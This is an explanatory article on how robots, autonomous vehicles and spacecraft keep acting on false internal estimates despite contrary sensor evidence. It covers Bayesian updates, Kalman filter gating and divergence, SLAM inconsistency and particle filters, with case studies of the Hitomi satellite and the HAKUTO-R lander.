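# How robots and autonomous vehicles hold on to a false belief, and how they recover

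## What is a persistent false belief in a machine?

Robots, self-driving cars and spacecraft choose their actions based on an internal estimate of the world, which roboticists call a belief. A belief may cover the machine's position and speed, the locations of nearby objects, or whether the last command worked. The machine may store it as numbers, symbols, text or neural network activations. The term refers only to this internal state and does not imply that the machine has a mind.

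Machines often form false beliefs, and the next few sensor readings usually correct them. A false belief is persistent if it continues to guide the machine's actions after the system has received evidence against it. The evidence condition matters most because it distinguishes a machine that needs more information from one that mishandles information it already has, such as an image from its own camera.

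### The loop from sensing to action

A robot or autonomous vehicle works in a loop. Sensors take readings, software turns the readings into an estimate, a planner chooses an action based on the estimate, and motors carry out the action. The action changes the world or the machine's place in it, and the sensors take new readings.

The robot needs an estimate because no sensor measures the state of the world directly, a condition called partial observability. Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in the standard textbook *Probabilistic robotics*, give several reasons: cameras cannot see through walls, noise disturbs every measurement, sensors break in ways that are hard to detect, motors slip and wear, and the robot's own models are only approximate. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office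 building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner and sometimes stays put when it should have moved. If the robot reacted only to its latest reading, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it has to keep some information from earlier readings and actions.

Kaelbling and her co-authors split the machine into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. The policy has no other access to the world, so even a perfect policy can choose the wrong action if the belief is false.

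In their framework, the belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. If it stored only the most likely floor, it would have no reason to go and read a sign on the wall.

Bayes' rule gives the way to update such a belief when a reading arrives:

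P(state | reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) / P(reading)

After a sensor reading, the new probability of a state is proportional to its old probability (the prior) multiplied by the chance of getting that reading if the state were true. Thrun and colleagues work through the example of a robot facing a door. Its detector reports "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. Starting from 0.5, one "open" report raises the probability that the door is open to 0.75. The robot then pushes the door. In the robot's model, a push has a 0.8 chance of opening a closed door, so the estimate rises to 0.95 before the detector takes another reading. A second "open" report raises it to 0.983.

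Part of that 0.983 comes from the robot's assumption that its push could open the door. If the door was locked, the push had no effect, and based on the same two reports, the probability should be only 0.9. Every estimator that predicts the effects of its actions can make this kind of error.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that reason with language and images, divides the loop into five functions: perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify. Verifying means judging whether an action achieved its purpose, which takes more than recording another image. Of the 64 benchmarks in the survey, only three explicitly score that judgement, and none of them is among the 31 for conventional robotic systems. A published success rate is therefore little evidence of whether a robot noticed its own failures.

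### Neighbouring faults

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a blue mug. At breakfast its camera recorded the mug on the kitchen table, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.999 to the mug being there. While the robot was in another room, someone moved the mug to the counter.

A sensor fault is a different problem from a persistent false belief. If a smear on the lens makes a bare table look as though a mug stands on it, the robot's belief is false, but nothing has yet contradicted it. Once the gripper closes on air and its touch sensor reports no contact, the robot has contrary evidence, and whether the false belief persists depends on how the robot handles that evidence.

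Not every short-lived error counts as a persistent false belief. After the mug is moved, the robot's belief about its location is bound to be wrong until the robot first looks, and perhaps for a few readings after that. There is no sharp cutoff, since a lag of three camera frames is harmless with a mug but may not be with a pedestrian.

A robot can also hold a correct belief and decide badly, for example by swinging its arm too fast and knocking the mug off the counter. Treating a high probability as a certainty is the same kind of mistake. Thrun and his co-authors point out that even the 0.983 in their own example can be too low to act on, as it would be if it were an autopilot's estimated chance of not crashing.

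### How evidence arrives and changes nothing

The robot now drives into the kitchen, and its camera records a bare table. It can still end up reaching for the mug there for any of three reasons.

The software may discard the image before using it. Sensors sometimes produce bad readings, so many estimators reject readings that are too improbable given the current estimate. For robots that navigate by landmarks, Thrun and colleagues recommend accepting a landmark only if its likelihood passes a threshold, because a single bad reading can greatly change the estimated position. In the kitchen, the software assigns a high probability to the mug being there, so it classes the image of bare wood as a detection failure and drops it. The belief stays at 0.999 however many images follow, because the test for a bad reading relies on the belief that the reading contradicts.

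The software may instead use the image but lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.991, so the robot still reaches for the table. This may be correct, because one image from an imperfect detector should not overturn a well-founded belief. It is a defect if the robot never had good grounds for 0.999, or if the evidence from later images does not accumulate.

The remaining possibility is that the estimator corrects the belief but the plan doesn't change. The robot now believes the mug is on the counter, but the planner has already issued a sequence of actions (lower the arm, close the gripper, lift, drive to the sofa). Nothing checks that sequence against the new estimate, so the robot drives to the sofa without the mug. Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Many recent robot policies issue movements in long chunks, which saves computation and makes motion smoother,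 but the robot is slow to react to a disturbance or a mistaken belief while a chunk runs. Replanning after every small movement takes a lot of computation and makes the robot's motion hesitant.

For understanding accidents, it makes sense to count this last case as a persistent false belief, even though one could argue that the belief is true and only the plan is out of date. The plan's target coordinates still contain the old location, and the motors act on those coordinates.

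In all three failures, an observer sees a gripper close over an empty table. An engineer can tell them apart from the logs, which contain a run of rejected images, a probability that falls too slowly, or a correct estimate alongside commands that no longer fit it. The failures also need different repairs. A better camera would help where the evidence is outweighed, but would do little for a robot that discards the images or never uses the updated estimate.

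Machines shouldn't simply change their beliefs more readily, because they can also change them too readily. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), which tests language models on reports of the kind that connected robots exchange, gives examples of this error. Given one piece of weak counterevidence, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B changed its leading hypothesis to "anomalous" with probability 0.53, while the reference answer kept the earlier state. In another case, with the time stamps removed, the same model treated a late report about an earlier period as current and ended undecided at 0.5 to 0.5. These are individual examples and don't show how often the error occurs.

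### How many contrary readings should it take?

Suppose the mug detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not the mug is there. A "no mug" reading is then nine times as probable when the mug is gone (0.9) as when it is present (0.1). A 0.999 probability that the mug is present equals odds of 999 to 1, and each independent "no mug" reading divides those odds by nine.

| Contrary readings | Probability that the mug is on the table, if the software assumes it stays put | The same, if the software allows a 1% chance before each reading that someone has taken it |
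|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.012 |

If the model assumes the mug stays put, four contrary readings reverse the belief. If the detector wrongly reports a mug along the way, that reading cancels one of the four. If the model makes a modest allowance for people moving things, as in the right-hand column, the belief falls to an even chance after two contrary readings and reverses at the third.

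If the prior is exactly 1, contrary readings can't lower it. After the first one, Bayes' rule gives (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1, and further readings give the same result because the alternative starts at zero and multiplying zero never raises it. A program can end up with a prior of 1 unintentionally, through rounding or by storing "the mug is on the table" as a fact with no probability attached. The 1% allowance for change fixes this by lowering the belief to 0.99 before the first reading.

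A subtler error is to treat readings as independent when they share a cause. If each camera frame that shows the mug multiplies the odds that it is there by 9, four frames raise even odds to 6,561 to 1. But if a single reflection in the tabletop produced all four, they should count as one reading, and the odds should be 9 to 1. Two independent contrary readings would reverse a belief held at 9 to 1, but it takes five to reverse one held at 6,561 to 1. After one second of video at 30 frames per second, it would take 31. The same mistake can overturn a true belief if the same glare spoils four frames and the robot counts them separately.

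Thrun and colleagues describe this problem in laser scanners, where neighbouring beams often share the same error and a robot that treats them as independent may become overconfident. They suggest using perhaps 8 evenly spaced beams out of 360, or raising each reading's probability to a power below one so that it counts for less. The second remedy makes the robot slower to correct a false belief, even when the readings are independent. With a power of one half, each mug reading divides the odds by three instead of nine, so reversing odds of 999 to 1 takes seven contrary readings rather than four.

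The same textbook nevertheless reports that estimators of this type are surprisingly robust in practice when their assumptions fail. It recommends defining the state so that the effects of whatever the model leaves out are close to random, unlike those of a reflection that stays in the same place all morning.

### Acting on the error

A robot's wrong belief affects its next readings, because the belief determines where the robot goes and where its camera points. Kaelbling and colleagues account for this in their theory, which does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because every action generally does both. For example, driving forward moves the robot and can also reveal a dead end if the robot crashes into it.

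In the kitchen, the robot drives up to the table and extends its arm. The arm now fills much of the picture, and the counter with the mug on it is behind the camera. If the robot's model assumes that closing the gripper usually secures the object, the belief "mug on table" becomes "mug in gripper", a new error derived from the first, and the robot leaves the room that holds the evidence of its mistake. It may also have knocked over a glass. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of memory in language-model agents, notes that for robots, "physical state has no undo".

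A robot that is wrongly certain of its position also has no reason to look for more evidence. Thrun and colleagues describe a robot in a symmetrical corridor whose belief has two equal peaks, and which can find out which one is correct only by entering one of the rooms. If the robot tracks its own uncertainty, it can choose to do so. They rate the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone carries a robot to a new place while it is running, as harder than starting out lost, because the robot "might believe it knows where it is while it does not". Researchers move robots in this way on purpose to test whether a method can recover from its own failures.

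The same thing can happen over much longer periods when a machine keeps notes. One of the software agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) had wrongly written in its memory file that its "Place" action could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for building the tallest tower rose significantly. An agent that follows such a note will rarely try placing blocks, so it will rarely get evidence that the note is wrong.

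### Three kinds of system

The form of a false belief depends on how the machine stores it. Numerical estimators store quantities such as position, speed and attitude, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which weights predictions and measurements according to their estimated uncertainties. In these estimators, a false belief is a wrong number, often with an uncertainty that is too small.

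Symbolic robot programs hold statements and derive plans from them. Suppose a program holds that the mug is on the table, that the camera works, and that a working camera detects any mug on the table. If the camera detects no mug, the program must drop at least one of these statements to stay consistent, but logic alone does not determine which. A program that drops "the camera works" stays consistent and keeps reaching toward the table for the mug.

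Language-model robots use either a language or vision-language model to choose the next step, or a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Their beliefs are the hardest to inspect. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design that appends every action and observation to a growing text and leaves the model to infer the current state again each time, so no explicit record of the belief exists. The paper uses "belief inertia" to mean the tendency to keep an earlier belief after an observation has contradicted it.

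Some designs do record the belief explicitly. The household-robot memory in *WorldLines* (2026) marks each stored fact as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. If a resident reports that a laptop is on the sofa, the memory keeps the report but rates it below a direct sighting. If the robot later sees the laptop on a table, the memory updates the location. If the resident then enters that room out of the robot's view, the memory can mark the location as uncertain. These labels help only if the robot's planner checks them before the robot moves its arm.

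## Why does an estimator stop listening to its sensors?

Numerical estimators can ignore correct readings, as the robot in the kitchen did. The weight they give a reading follows from simple arithmetic and depends on the estimator's own figure for its uncertainty. If that figure is much too small, the estimator barely responds to its sensors or ignores them altogether.

### One cycle of a Kalman filter

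Take a drone that hovers while a range finder measures its height above whatever lies below. Its Kalman filter stores an estimate of the height, x, and a variance, P, which states how uncertain that estimate is. (When a filter estimates several quantities, P becomes a matrix of variances and correlations, the covariance.) Each reading z sets off four steps:

1. Predict. The filter carries x forward using a model of the motion. Here the model assumes a constant height, so x stays the same. P grows by Q, the process noise, which allows for changes that the model leaves out.
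2. Compute the innovation, z − x, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction.
3. Compute the gain, K = P / (P + R), where R is the variance of the sensor's noise.
4. Update. The estimate x moves by K times the innovation, and P shrinks to (1 − K) × P.

If the estimate's variance P equals the sensor's noise variance R, the gain K is one half and the estimate x moves halfway to the reading. If P is a hundredth of R, x moves about 1% of the way.

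The formulas for the gain K and the covariance P do not include the reading z, so P shrinks just as fast when the readings contradict the estimate as when they confirm it. For the same reason, engineers can compute the gains of a linear filter in advance and store them in a table, as Carpenter and D'Souza point out in *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (2025), a NASA handbook.

### A ten-metre jump

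Suppose the sensor noise has a variance of 1 m² and the engineer has set the process noise to zero. After the first reading, P, the variance of the filter's estimate, is 1 m². The second reading has a gain of 1/2 and leaves P at 1/2, and the third has a gain of 1/3 and leaves P at 1/3. The filter is computing a plain average of the readings. After 99 readings P is 1/99, which is a standard deviation of about 10 cm.

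The drone now flies off the edge of a flat roof, and its height above the surface below jumps by 10 m. The next gain is (1/99) / (1/99 + 1) = 1/100, so the first new reading moves the estimate by only 10 cm. After 100 new readings, the filter has averaged 99 old heights with 100 new ones, and the remaining error is 10 × 99/199, or about 5 m. By then P has fallen to 1/199, so the filter's calculated standard deviation is 7 cm, about a seventieth of the actual error.

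A little process noise changes this greatly. If the engineer had set Q to 0.01 m² per step from the start, P would have settled at about 0.105 m² before each reading. The gain would then have been 0.095, so each new reading would have removed 9.5% of the remaining error. The table gives the average error in both cases.

| Readings since the jump | Error without process noise | Standard deviation that this filter reports | Error with process noise of 0.01 m² per step |
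|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 m | 0.10 m | 9.05 m |
| 24 | 8.05 m | 0.09 m | 0.91 m |
| 100 | 4.97 m | 0.07 m | under 0.01 m |
| 891 | 1.00 m | 0.03 m | under 0.01 m |

Most practical filters also have an innovation gate, which discards a reading if its innovation is implausibly large. The innovation should have a variance of P + R, so a three-sigma gate discards any reading that differs from the prediction by more than 3√(P + R). In the filter without process noise, that limit is 3√1.0101, or 3.02 m. The new readings differ from the prediction by about 10 m, so one can pass only if its noise is close to −7 m, a seven-sigma event with a chance of about 1 in 700 billion.

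A discarded reading changes neither x nor P. Without process noise, P cannot grow, so the gate stays 3.02 m wide. The filter then rejects every new reading, even though the range finder is working perfectly, until someone resets the filter or inflates P from outside.

With process noise, P grows by 0.01 for each rejected reading, so the gate slowly widens. An innovation of exactly 10 m passes once 3√(P + 1) reaches 10, which requires P = 10.11. Starting from 0.105, that takes about 1,000 steps. Real readings scatter by a metre or so, and an unusually low one will get through sooner. In half of all cases, the filter accepts one within about 560 steps. By then P is about 5.7 and the gain is 0.85, so a single reading moves the estimate by more than 6 m, and most of the remaining error disappears over the next ten or so readings. Without the gate, the same filter would have recovered in 24 readings.

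The software of the Japanese satellite Hitomi and of the lunar lander HAKUTO-R also rejected correct readings because they disagreed with its estimate.

### Why engineers use gates anyway

If a reflection makes the range finder read 1,000 m too high, the drone's filter with process noise moves its estimate by 95 m unless a gate discards the reading. Bad readings can also occur when satellite navigation signals bounce off buildings, a camera matches the wrong features, or a failed sensor repeats the same number for hours.

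Carpenter and D'Souza give another reason for gating, which applies even if the sensor noise behaves exactly as the model assumes. Most navigation uses the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships, such as the one between a bearing and a position, with straight lines drawn at the current estimate. A large innovation takes the filter outside the region where the straight line is a good approximation, so they consider gating essential in such filters. They also report that NASA flew extended Kalman filters on dozens of Gemini and Apollo missions and well over a hundred Shuttle missions, and that nobody ever attributed a failure to one. However, the Shuttle's filter had a switch that could override the gate.

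Gates also discard valid readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) simulated a tracking filter whose model and noise settings were exactly right. A gate that should pass 95% of valid readings passed 93.6%, and the average position error was about two thirds larger than without a gate.

Next, Or let the software adjust R automatically from the innovations, as many systems do. The software could use only innovations that had passed the gate, which removes the large ones. In two dimensions, the average normalised square of those that remain is 1.685, below the textbook value of 2 that engineers use to check a filter's consistency. The tuning rule responds to such a shortfall by lowering R, and it cut R to 0.797 of its true value. This narrowed the gate, and the share of accepted readings fell to 91.0%. When Or corrected the rule to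 account for the missing large innovations, R ended at 1.042 of its true value. An automatic tuner can therefore make a filter more likely to reject sensor readings even when the filter and the sensors are working properly.

Late data can also fail the gate, as *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out. If a car travels at 30 m/s and its camera software takes 0.2 seconds to deliver a position, an accurate reading is 6 m behind the car when it arrives. Takayama, Urakubo and Tamaki (2021) found through simulation and theory that rejecting reflected satellite signals in cities can itself degrade the filter, because the remaining satellites may be badly placed for fixing a position.

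Some designs lower the weight of a suspect reading instead of discarding it. The filter in *Adaptive Covariance and Quaternion-Focused Hybrid Error-State EKF/UKF for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025) raises R when indicators such as illumination suggest that the images are unreliable. At the maximum value of R, the images have practically no effect, much as if a gate had rejected them. The indicators have the advantage of coming from the images, so a wrong estimate alone should not trigger them.

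### What the theory guarantees

For a linear system with a correct model, filtering theory gives two main conditions under which the effect of a wrong starting estimate fades exponentially. The readings, taken together, must determine every quantity that the filter estimates (observability), and process noise must reach all of those quantities (controllability). In the drone's filter with process noise, each reading multiplies the effect of the starting error by 0.905.

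*Stability properties of Kalman-Bucy filters* (Anderson, 1971) relaxed the controllability condition and found that the error can still die out, though not necessarily at a uniform rate. The drone's filter without process noise behaves this way. An error that arises after n readings takes n more to halve, which means 99 in the example and a million for a filter that has already averaged a million. This filter would still count as stable under the theory, even though it may correct errors too slowly to be safe.

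These results apply to a filter that starts with a wrong estimate but has a correct model. The drone's filter assumed a constant height, so its model was wrong once the drone flew off the roof. The results also assume that the filter uses every reading, but a gate discards some. Most robots are also nonlinear systems. Carpenter and D’Souza know of no way to establish observability everywhere for such systems, so an extended Kalman filter may fail to converge from some starting points.

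The fact that the error covariance P and the gain K settle to steady values doesn't prove much either. *Predictability and Unpredictability in Kalman Filtering* (Byrnes, Lindquist and McGregor, 1991) showed that the filter equations also converge for many parameter settings that don't correspond to any possible random process.

### Wrong models and wrong noise settings

A filter diverges when its actual error grows far beyond the error it reports. Schlee, Standish and Toda described the problem in 1967. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) derived a way to calculate the actual error alongside the reported one when both the motion model and the noise settings are wrong. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) distinguished "apparent" divergence, in which the error levels off at a value larger than the filter reports, from "true" divergence,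 in which it grows without limit.

The drone can produce both. Suppose it climbs 10 cm per step from the first reading while the model still assumes a constant height. With process noise of 0.01 m² per step, the estimate settles about 0.95 m too low, while the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.31 m. Without process noise, the estimate is the average of all past heights. After 1,000 readings it is 50 m too low, and the filter reports a standard deviation of 3 cm.

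The usual remedy is to increase the process noise, which here reduces the error from 50 m to less than a metre. Fitzgerald found that this does not always work. It also raises the filter's gain, which lets more sensor noise into the estimate.

Rounding errors can also corrupt the covariance matrix P. Anderson and Moore (1979) warn that with very accurate sensors, P can end up no longer describing any possible uncertainty. They recommend storing its square root instead, which needs only half as many significant digits.

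### Certainty from a straight-line approximation

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to build a map while working out where it is on that map, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). For more than a decade, researchers assumed that a Kalman filter could do this soundly if it tracked all the correlations between the robot and its landmarks. Julier and Uhlmann refuted this in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (2001), using a parked vehicle as the counterexample.

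Their simulated vehicle stood still and repeatedly measured the distance and direction to one beacon whose position it did not know beforehand. These readings give the beacon's position relative to the vehicle but contain no information about which way the vehicle faces, so the filter's initial heading standard deviation of 5° should not have changed. By the end of the run, the heading variance had fallen below 6% of its starting value, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.2°.

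The cause is the straight-line approximation. When the filter adds the beacon to its map, it links error in the beacon's position to error in the heading, using slopes calculated at the current estimates. Each noisy reading then shifts the estimates a little, so the next slopes differ slightly from the originals. Terms that should cancel leave a remainder, which the filter treats as information about the heading. Raising R doesn't help, because the mismatch exists for any finite value of R.

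In a longer simulation, a vehicle drove in circles among five beacons. The filter looked sound for 3,000 time steps but was clearly overconfident before 5,000. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that researchers had missed the fault because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the missing heading information.

Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2008) proved a more general result in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*. Rotating or shifting the whole building together with the robot would leave every reading unchanged, so the readings can't determine the robot's absolute position or heading. The filter's approximation of the system has fewer of these undetectable changes than the real system, and P shrinks in directions where the readings give no information. In another paper, they call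 an estimator consistent if its errors average zero and their covariance is no larger than the one it calculates. By that definition, the parked vehicle's filter is inconsistent.

Systems that combine a camera with motion sensors have the same fault, and researchers are still working on it. *T-ESKF* (2025) proposes a filter that avoids the mismatch. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) cites experiments in which the inconsistency disappeared when the filter made its straight-line approximations at the true state. This supports the diagnosis, but a robot can't do the same in practice because it has only an estimate of its true state.

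### Counting one error thousands of times

A single update from a laser scanner can make an estimator far more overconfident than linearisation does over hundreds of updates. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) tested four filters that estimate a vehicle's movement from laser scans, three of which also use motion sensors. It compared the uncertainty that each filter reported with the filter's actual error on 67 recorded tracks. The reported covariances were between two and seven orders of magnitude too small.

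On the 12 easier tracks, three of the filters were accurate, with typical errors below 30 cm. But they reported so little uncertainty that the region meant to contain the true position 90% of the time almost never did. On the 55 harder tracks, which include featureless and symmetrical places, each filter lost track of its position on at least 21. The worst case was in an urban tunnel, where a filter reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its position estimate was off by kilometres.

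As with the glare on the kitchen table, the estimator becomes overconfident because it treats measurements that share an error as independent. The filter Fast-LIO2 matches about 5,700 laser points per scan and assigns each a noise variance of 0.001 m². If the points are independent and their information divides evenly between three directions, the variance in each direction is 0.001 / 1,900 m², a standard deviation of 0.7 mm. The actual error on the same track was 6 cm. A badly calibrated mounting, a clock offset or a distorted map shifts all 5,700 points together. To make the reported uncertainty match the error, Rønning and colleagues would have had to count each scan as one or two independent points.

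They also tried the obvious correction, adding one shared error per scan to the filter's noise model. Applied to a single update, this closed only about a seventh of the gap on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that most of the missing uncertainty comes from the map. The filters match every scan against the map as if it were exact, although they built it from their own earlier estimates.

A different type of estimator, which keeps a window of past scans open to revision, was much less overconfident on the easier tracks, but its covariance was still about 30 times too small. All four filters belong to one family, so other designs may do better. For these four, the reported uncertainty came almost entirely from the configuration file, and a planner that used it to decide when to slow down would not have done so when lost.

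### Recognising the wrong place

Mapping systems correct their accumulated drift by recognising places they have already visited. When the software finds a match, it adds a constraint that the two positions are the same and adjusts the whole map to fit. If a building has two identical corridors, the software may match the wrong one. It then bends the map to bring the corridors together and compares later readings with the bent map. Evenly spaced doors in the wrong corridor will make the match seem correct.

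Many systems therefore reduce the weight of any constraint that fits badly with the rest of the map. This limits the damage from false matches, but it can also prevent a correct match from fixing a map that is wrong. If a robot's position estimate has drifted by 5 m on its way round a large building, the correct match disagrees with its map by 5 m and looks like an error. *MAC-I²* (2026) criticizes systems that combine cameras and motion sensors on similar grounds. Most use fixed or hand-tuned covariances, and those that reduce the weight of badly fitting readings still judge them by the misfit, which does not show how reliable a reading is.

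### When no particle is left near the truth

A particle filter represents the belief as many guesses, called particles, and can keep several separate possibilities open. After each reading, the filter weights every particle by how well it predicts that reading. It then draws a new set at random, favoring particles with higher weights, so those that fit the reading well tend to be copied and the rest tend to be dropped.

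Suppose the filter has 1,000 particles and the true location has a probability of 0.001. On average, one particle will represent that location in the next draw, but if the draws are independent, the chance that none will is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. Thrun and colleagues call this particle deprivation. Once no particle is left near the truth, later readings can't restore that possibility, because the filter only reweights the particles it has. Even if they all fit the new readings terribly, the filter scales their weights to add up to one, so a poor guess can end up with a high weight.

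A particle filter can settle on the wrong location even when the sensor readings fit two locations equally well. Say 100 particles are split evenly between two identical corridors, and the robot stays parked. When the filter draws a new set of particles, chance makes one group larger than the other, and the imbalance carries over into the next draw. After about 140 draws on average, all the particles are in the same corridor, and half the time it is the wrong one. The robot, like Julier and Uhlmann's parked vehicle, becomes certain without any new information. Using more particles slows this down, as does drawing a new set only when the weights have become very uneven.

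### Estimators that learn

Some recent estimators replace parts of the Kalman filter with a neural network. KalmanNet, which *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) aims to improve, uses a network that learns the gain from examples. It needs no settings for Q and R, and it performed better than the standard filter when the motion model was wrong. However, it does not calculate P, so it provides no variance for setting the width of an innovation gate.

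Adding a second output for P does not solve the problem if training rewards only the accuracy of the estimate. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) notes that the usual training target, the squared error of the estimate, does not control the reported covariance. A network that reports an uncertainty of 1 cm gets the same score as one that reports 10 m if their estimates are equally good. *Unscented KalmanNet* therefore adds a penalty when the reported variances differ from the squared errors. The penalty leaves out the correlations between quantities, which were wrong in the parked vehicle's filter.

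## What happened when spacecraft and aircraft acted on a wrong estimate?

The Japanese satellite Hitomi and the lunar lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1 failed by rejecting correct readings, much as the drone did when it flew off the roof. Software on the Mars lander Schiaparelli and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners failed by accepting bad readings instead. NASA's DART spacecraft ran into trouble because it repeatedly discarded its estimate and started again from a biased measurement.

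### Hitomi: cancelling a rotation that did not exist

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. The satellite used two instruments to determine its attitude, the direction it pointed. Gyroscopes measured its rate of turn, and the software added up these rates to get an angle. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, called a bias, which makes the calculated angle drift. A star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars, measured the angle directly. A Kalman filter compared the two angles and estimated the bias, which the software then subtracted from the gyroscope readings.

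JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations. Early on 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a new target, and the Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00 Japanese time. At 04:10 the tracker began to follow stars and the software reset the filter. After a reset the filter ran with a high gain, so its bias estimate would normally jump to a large value and then settle. This time the tracker lost its stars before the estimate had settled. With no new readings to correct it, the estimate stayed at 21.7° per hour, while the real bias was about 0.3° per hour.

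Hitomi was pointing steadily at its target, but after subtracting the false bias, the software calculated that the satellite was rotating. To cancel this supposed rotation, the control system changed the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy discs that turn a satellite when they speed up or slow down. This set Hitomi turning at about 22° per hour. The estimated attitude was now steady, while the true attitude kept moving further from it.

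By 04:14 the star tracker was working again and measuring the true attitude, but the software ignored any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1°. At 21.7° per hour, the error grows by 0.36° per minute and passes 1° after 2 minutes and 46 seconds. If the error began to build up at 04:10, the tracker probably recovered only a minute or so too late. The limit stayed at 1° while the error kept growing. The table shows how large the error would have been with that same start time.

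| Japanese time | Error in the estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | 0° | The star tracker starts following stars and the software resets the filter |
| 04:13 | 1° | The error passes the limit for accepting star readings |
| 04:14 | 1.4° | The tracker is working again, and the software rejects its readings |
| 05:49 | 36° | A ground station receives telemetry with an abnormal attitude and low power |
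| 07:31 | 73° | Second contact, attitude still abnormal |
| 09:52 | 124° | Third contact, with the reaction wheels close to their limit |

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor, which could have exposed the error as the solar panels turned away from the Sun. But the software's check on the Sun's direction calculated that direction from the attitude estimate. Because the estimate was wrong, the calculated direction was also wrong, and the check did not detect the error.

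JAXA gives a reason for each of these design choices, and most of the reasons concern observing time. The high gain after a reset let the satellite start observing soon after each turn. The gain had caused the same jump in the bias estimate before, but star readings had kept arriving and the estimate had settled quickly. The 1° limit protected the estimate from sporadic noise in the star tracker. The designers also considered the gyroscopes accurate enough to use without star readings for a while, and expected ground staff to handle longer gaps.

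Hitomi had a second star tracker, but the designers did not treat it as a backup. If either tracker dropped out, the software was designed to use neither, because switching between them could disturb the attitude for minutes. On 26 March only one was in use, since engineers had not finished adjusting the settings. That tracker probably lost track of the stars because one of those settings, which JAXA had planned to tune later, was still at its default value and left it too few bright stars to work with.

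The designers left the sun sensor out of the check because it measured accurately only within 20°, while the Sun could be up to 30° off in normal operation. Including it might have triggered needless switches to a safe mode, interrupting observations. They also considered an automatic alarm for long periods without an accepted star reading, but decided that people on the ground could watch for this. JAXA found that the project had not communicated the procedure well enough. A review committee had noticed that the bias estimate rose after a reset, but after later discussions the filter was judged to need no adjustment, though not every member agreed.

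Hitomi used magnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field to take momentum out of its reaction wheels. Because its attitude estimate was wrong, the magnets pushed in the wrong directions, and by the last contact the wheels' momentum had reached 112 of the permitted 120 newton-metre-seconds. Soon afterwards, the software switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters and the sun sensor to point the solar panels at the Sun. This should have saved the satellite despite the wrong estimate.

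But the thruster settings were wrong. About four weeks earlier, a contractor's operator had calculated new settings for use after Hitomi extended a boom that would change its balance. The operator was supposed to make the negative numbers positive when copying them from one software tool to another, but was doing the job for the first time, without a manual, and left the signs unchanged. Nobody tested the settings in the simulator before JAXA sent them to the satellite. When the thrusters fired, they made Hitomi spin faster until, at about 10:37, its solar panels broke off. JAXA calculated that the panels could withstand a spin of about 150° per second, roughly 25,000 times the rate at which the false bias had turned the satellite.

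### HAKUTO-R Mission 1: a cliff that looked like a broken sensor

HAKUTO-R Mission 1 was a lunar lander built and operated by the Japanese company ispace. It estimated its altitude from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and checked the estimate against a laser rangefinder. During the first part of its descent on 26 April 2023, the estimate matched the rangefinder's measurements.

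The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed. The software classed the reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder's altitude data.

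The rangefinder was working correctly. When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 km up, upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown. The 3 km cliff explains only part of this error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its statement. At 1 m/s, the lander would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel first and fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 m/s, according to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing.

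The engineers had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed. The filter was better suited to the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after engineers had settled the design at the critical design review in February 2021. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the company wanted to maximise the mission's benefit for itself and its payload customers.

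ispace had run many landing simulations but found afterwards that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. The simulations therefore gave little warning that a healthy sensor could produce such a jump. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace because the fault went back to requirements that ispace had set.

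### Schiaparelli: a correct radar and a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars to practise landing there, but it crashed on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired as ESA's inspector general.
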